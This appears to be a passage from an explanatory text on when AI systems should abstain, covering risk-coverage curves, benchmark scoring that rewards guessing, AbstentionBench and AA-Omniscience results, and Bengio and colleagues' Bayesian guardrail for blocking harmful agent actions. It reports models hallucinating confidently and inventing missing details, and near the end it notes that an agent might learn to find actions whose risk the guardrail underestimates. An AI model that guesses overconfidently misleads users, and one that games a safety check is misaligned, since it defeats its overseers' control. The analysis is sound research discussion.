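Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw a risk-coverage curve, one sorts the answers from the most confident to the least, then plots the risk as the system answers more and more of them. The network in the first section gave 50 answers with a confidence of 0.9 (40 right), 30 with 0.7 (18 right) and 20 with 0.5 (10 right). That gives three points on the curve:

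| Which answers it gives | Coverage | Risk | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.9 | 50% | 20% | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| 0.7 or above | 80% | 27.5% | 58 − 66 = −8 |
| All | 100% | 32% | 68 − 96 = −28 |

The curve depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. If the network had stated confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 for the same three groups, the curve would be the same. But a user who had decided in advance to accept any answer with confidence above 0.75 would accept all 100 answers and score −28 instead of 10.

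With labelled examples, that user could read a better threshold from the curve, such as 0.97, without correcting the confidences. This works only while new questions are similar to the labelled ones. The confidences need to be calibrated if the user fixes the threshold in advance or adjusts it to the stakes of each question.

Coverage should stop growing when the accuracy of the next answers, rather than of all the answers so far, falls below the threshold t. Looking at average accuracy makes the curve easy to misread. Suppose t is 0.7 and the first 80 answers are 72.5% right. The average is above the threshold, but the last 30 of those answers are only 60% right, and leaving them out raises the score from 6.7 to 16.7.

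### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is the rule above with t = 0, so a guess is worth making however unlikely it is to be right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently. Developers use the scores to choose between models and training methods, so models that guess have an advantage over models that abstain.

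Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but judging by its instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces factual errors to the initial training on text. When a well-trained base model has seen too little to know someone's birthday, it spreads its probability over many plausible dates. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training could teach it to abstain on these, but accuracy scores reward guessing instead.

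The main example in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) comes from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three columns of results below are from that article, and the others are calculated from them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4 | −56 |
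| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 | −201 |

Per 100 questions, o4-mini gives two more right answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but also 49 more wrong ones. If a right answer scores one point and an abstention scores zero, o4-mini scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 2/49, or about 0.04 points. With a penalty of one point, both models score below zero, so a program that always abstained would beat them.

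Kalai and colleagues propose adding to the question an instruction to answer only if confidence is above a threshold t, along with the penalty for a mistake. (Their 2025 text gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) A tester can then compare a model's accuracy and errors at several thresholds without asking it for a numerical confidence.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how this would change a developer's incentives. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. To reduce hallucinations, each model answered twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Under ordinary grading, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high accuracy score would reject the method.

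They then stated the scoring in each question, using the equivalent of penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The two-answer method now scored higher than a single answer for every model at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, however, they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that result doesn't test abstention.

Without the two-answer method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. This means that less than 75% of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and less than 90% at a penalty of 9, even though the question included an instruction to abstain below those levels of confidence. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Stating the penalty exposes overconfidence and may encourage developers to fix it, but the experiment didn't test whether training on the new scores would improve the models.

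### Objections to the proposal

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers. They say their additions are to tell the model the penalty and to change the main benchmarks, because a few specialist tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

OpenAI argues that some real questions have no available answer, whatever the size of the model. This is its reply to another objection, that models will soon know enough, or search well enough, to make abstention unnecessary. Kalai and colleagues add that ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever a search finds nothing.

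The thresholds are also arbitrary, since the harm from a mistake depends on who is asking and why. The reply is that an arbitrary threshold is still fair if the model is given it. If the threshold is hidden, its value could determine whether a model that often abstains scores higher than one that rarely does. This argument is convincing for benchmarks, but chatbot users rarely state a penalty for mistakes, so the developer still has to choose a default.

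Kalai and colleagues concede that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories. These categories don't account for the size of an error or for useful responses such as giving a year instead of an exact date or asking what the user meant.

Scoring also can't fully explain why models guess. The GPT-5 model abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions even though most benchmarks rewarded guessing at the time, so developers can train models to abstain. One way is to train with a Brier penalty, as RLCR does, which rewards a model for reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

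### Questions without an answer

Every SimpleQA question has an answer, though a model may not know it. But many real questions can't be answered by anyone as they stand. If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, for example, the right response is to ask what the dog weighs.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 data sets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out necessary information, depend on opinion or concern events after the model's training. The researchers made some of the mathematics questions by deleting everything before the final sentence of a problem. They measured how often each model abstained on the unanswerable questions, counting a response as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the difficulty or asked for clarification.

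The 20 models, from 2024 and early 2025, were much better at abstaining on some data sets than on others. They were nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers, but some almost never abstained on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights had similar averages.

Training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average. The comparison is fairly clean because it pairs each reasoning model with the model its developers started from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention declined even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions. When a question lacked necessary information, they often invented it and then solved the resulting problem.

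Letting s1.1 reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, raised its accuracy but either lowered its abstention rate or left it unchanged. Its reasoning often mentioned uncertainty that the final answer omitted. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward is the cause. Rewarding a model only for definite correct answers, on problems that all have one, does not teach it that some problems have no answer.

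Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more often than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggests they used reasoning to recognise what they didn't know. The results are compatible, because recognising that you don't know a fact is different from noticing that a question omits a fact needed to answer it, and the models were also trained differently.

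A system prompt describing when to abstain made both kinds of model abstain more often, without making them refuse many more answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem, but it is easy to try. Their figures depend on an automatic judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with people on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models may come from the judge's errors.

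### Recent results on a test that penalises mistakes

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis that tests factual knowledge in areas such as law, health and software. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and a confidence threshold of 0.5 for answering.

It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all questions. In November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was right on 39% of questions and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on 0.81 × 61% = 49% of all questions. Grok 4 was equally accurate but had a hallucination rate of 64%, so it was wrong on only 39% of all questions.

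The other rows below use results that Artificial Analysis published between March and autumn 2026. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, and the last column applies a penalty of 3 to the rounded percentages.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Published penalty (1) | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | −108 |
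| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 0 | −78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 | −64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | −11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 37 | −11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 44 |

(Rounding makes the last row add up to 101%. Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.)

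From the earlier of the two Gemini 3 models to the later one, the share of questions given a definite answer fell by 19 percentage points. Accuracy fell by only one point, while the share of wrong answers fell by 18. If the later model had abstained at random, more than half of the answers it withheld would have been right. The models may also differ in factual knowledge, but the comparison suggests that the later one abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

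GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis's April results, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had a much better score because it gave far fewer wrong answers. By September, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis's ranking with 44 points, one more than Claude Fable 5.1.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 8 points under the published penalty for wrong answers, although Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon would lead by 42 points with a penalty of 3, while Claude Fable 5.1 would lead by 9 with no penalty. A reliability ranking therefore depends on the size of the penalty, although models might also abstain more if they were told of a larger one.

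A low hallucination rate does not by itself make a model useful, since a program that always abstains has a rate of zero. In August, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model whose accuracy was far below the highest listed.

### What abstaining costs

Abstaining also withholds right answers. In the example of 100 answers, a threshold of 0.75 removes 22 wrong answers and 28 right ones. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, this gains 66 − 28 = 38 points. With a penalty of 1, it loses 6. A developer who sets the threshold too high in order to avoid embarrassment makes the system less useful.

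The loss from abstaining is smaller if another system or a person can answer the question. *AA-Omniscience* suggests that models with modest knowledge but few hallucinations may suit systems that pass difficult questions to search engines or other tools. Passing questions to people is more expensive. If a company receives 10,000 questions a day and its model abstains on 37%, its staff have to answer 3,700 a day.

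The same threshold can also affect groups of users differently. Suppose a medical assistant is perfectly calibrated in both English and Welsh, but its confidence falls below the threshold on 20% of English questions and 60% of Welsh ones. It will then abstain three times as often in Welsh. Lowering the threshold for Welsh would produce more answers, but the extra ones would be less reliable. The better remedy is to improve the model's accuracy in Welsh.

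If the assistant is instead overconfident in Welsh, it will answer too often and give Welsh speakers more wrong answers. Separate thresholds can help. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates are poor and proposed a different threshold for each class. The same approach could work for groups of users, provided there are enough labelled examples from each.

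A confidence threshold cannot separate wrong answers from right ones when the model gives both the same confidence. Suppose a model gives 600 of 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.99, and 30 of those are wrong because its training text repeated a misconception. If the system gives only those 600 answers, 5% of them are wrong, and raising the threshold above 0.99 would remove the right answers along with the wrong ones. Yax and colleagues' models had this weakness on unfamiliar subjects. Catching such errors requires outside evidence, such as a document that contradicts the answer.

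### Blocking actions that might cause harm

For a system that acts, abstaining means not taking an action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an action if a plausible theory of the world gives it too high a probability of causing harm.

The guardrail keeps a posterior over theories, much as a Bayesian network keeps one over weights. Suppose three theories remain for a proposed action:

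| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The Bayesian average is the sum of the products, 0.043. If the limit is 0.05, a guardrail that uses the average allows the action, even though it would be very dangerous if C were true.

Bengio and colleagues' simplest alternative finds the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's probability of harm as the estimate. Here that theory is C, so the estimate is 0.9 and the guardrail blocks the action. They prove that, after enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof requires independent observations from one fixed source and doesn't establish how much data is enough.

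Another version allows the data to change over time, as they do when an agent's actions affect what it sees next. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, it keeps A and B but drops C, because 0.02 is less than 5% of 1. The estimate is the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps, here 0.2. The bound is

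true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

and it holds at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

The proof works because evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. It therefore stays above α, and since the total it is compared with can't exceed 1, the guardrail never drops it.

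The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list, with a prior above zero. The list can be infinite but must be countable, meaning the theories can be numbered. Every theory must also give a probability for harm, which someone has to define as an event that either happens or doesn't. If no theory on the list is true, the guarantee doesn't hold, however cautious the guardrail is.

The condition on α can also be very strict. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simple game with ten actions, where an unknown list of ten zeros and ones determines the average rewards. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the game, so the actions with the highest average rewards tend to be the dangerous ones. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. For a 95% guarantee, α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

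When α was near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also most rewards. When α was near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the plain Bayesian average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. Over 10,000 games per setting, the cautious guardrails therefore had no clear practical advantage over averaging, even with few theories and an exact posterior.

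Small risks also add up over repeated actions. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit on the probability of an explosion was 0.1 per action, because 25 actions at that limit have about a 93% chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.9²⁵). Keeping the total risk to 5% would require a limit of about 0.002 per action.

Nobody has yet worked out how to do most of this computation in a real AI system. It is impossible to list every theory of the world or calculate an exact posterior over them, and before each action the guardrail has to find the plausible theory that gives the highest probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate the posterior and find that theory quickly. They would also like to use partial theories that cover only what matters for the decision, and to turn an ordinary-language description of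 harm into an event that can be assigned a probability.

The bound applies to the exact posterior. A trained network only approximates that posterior, so it can be miscalibrated and might give a dangerous theory too little probability. An agent that proposes many actions might then learn to find those whose risk the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with limiting how often the guardrail blocks harmless actions.
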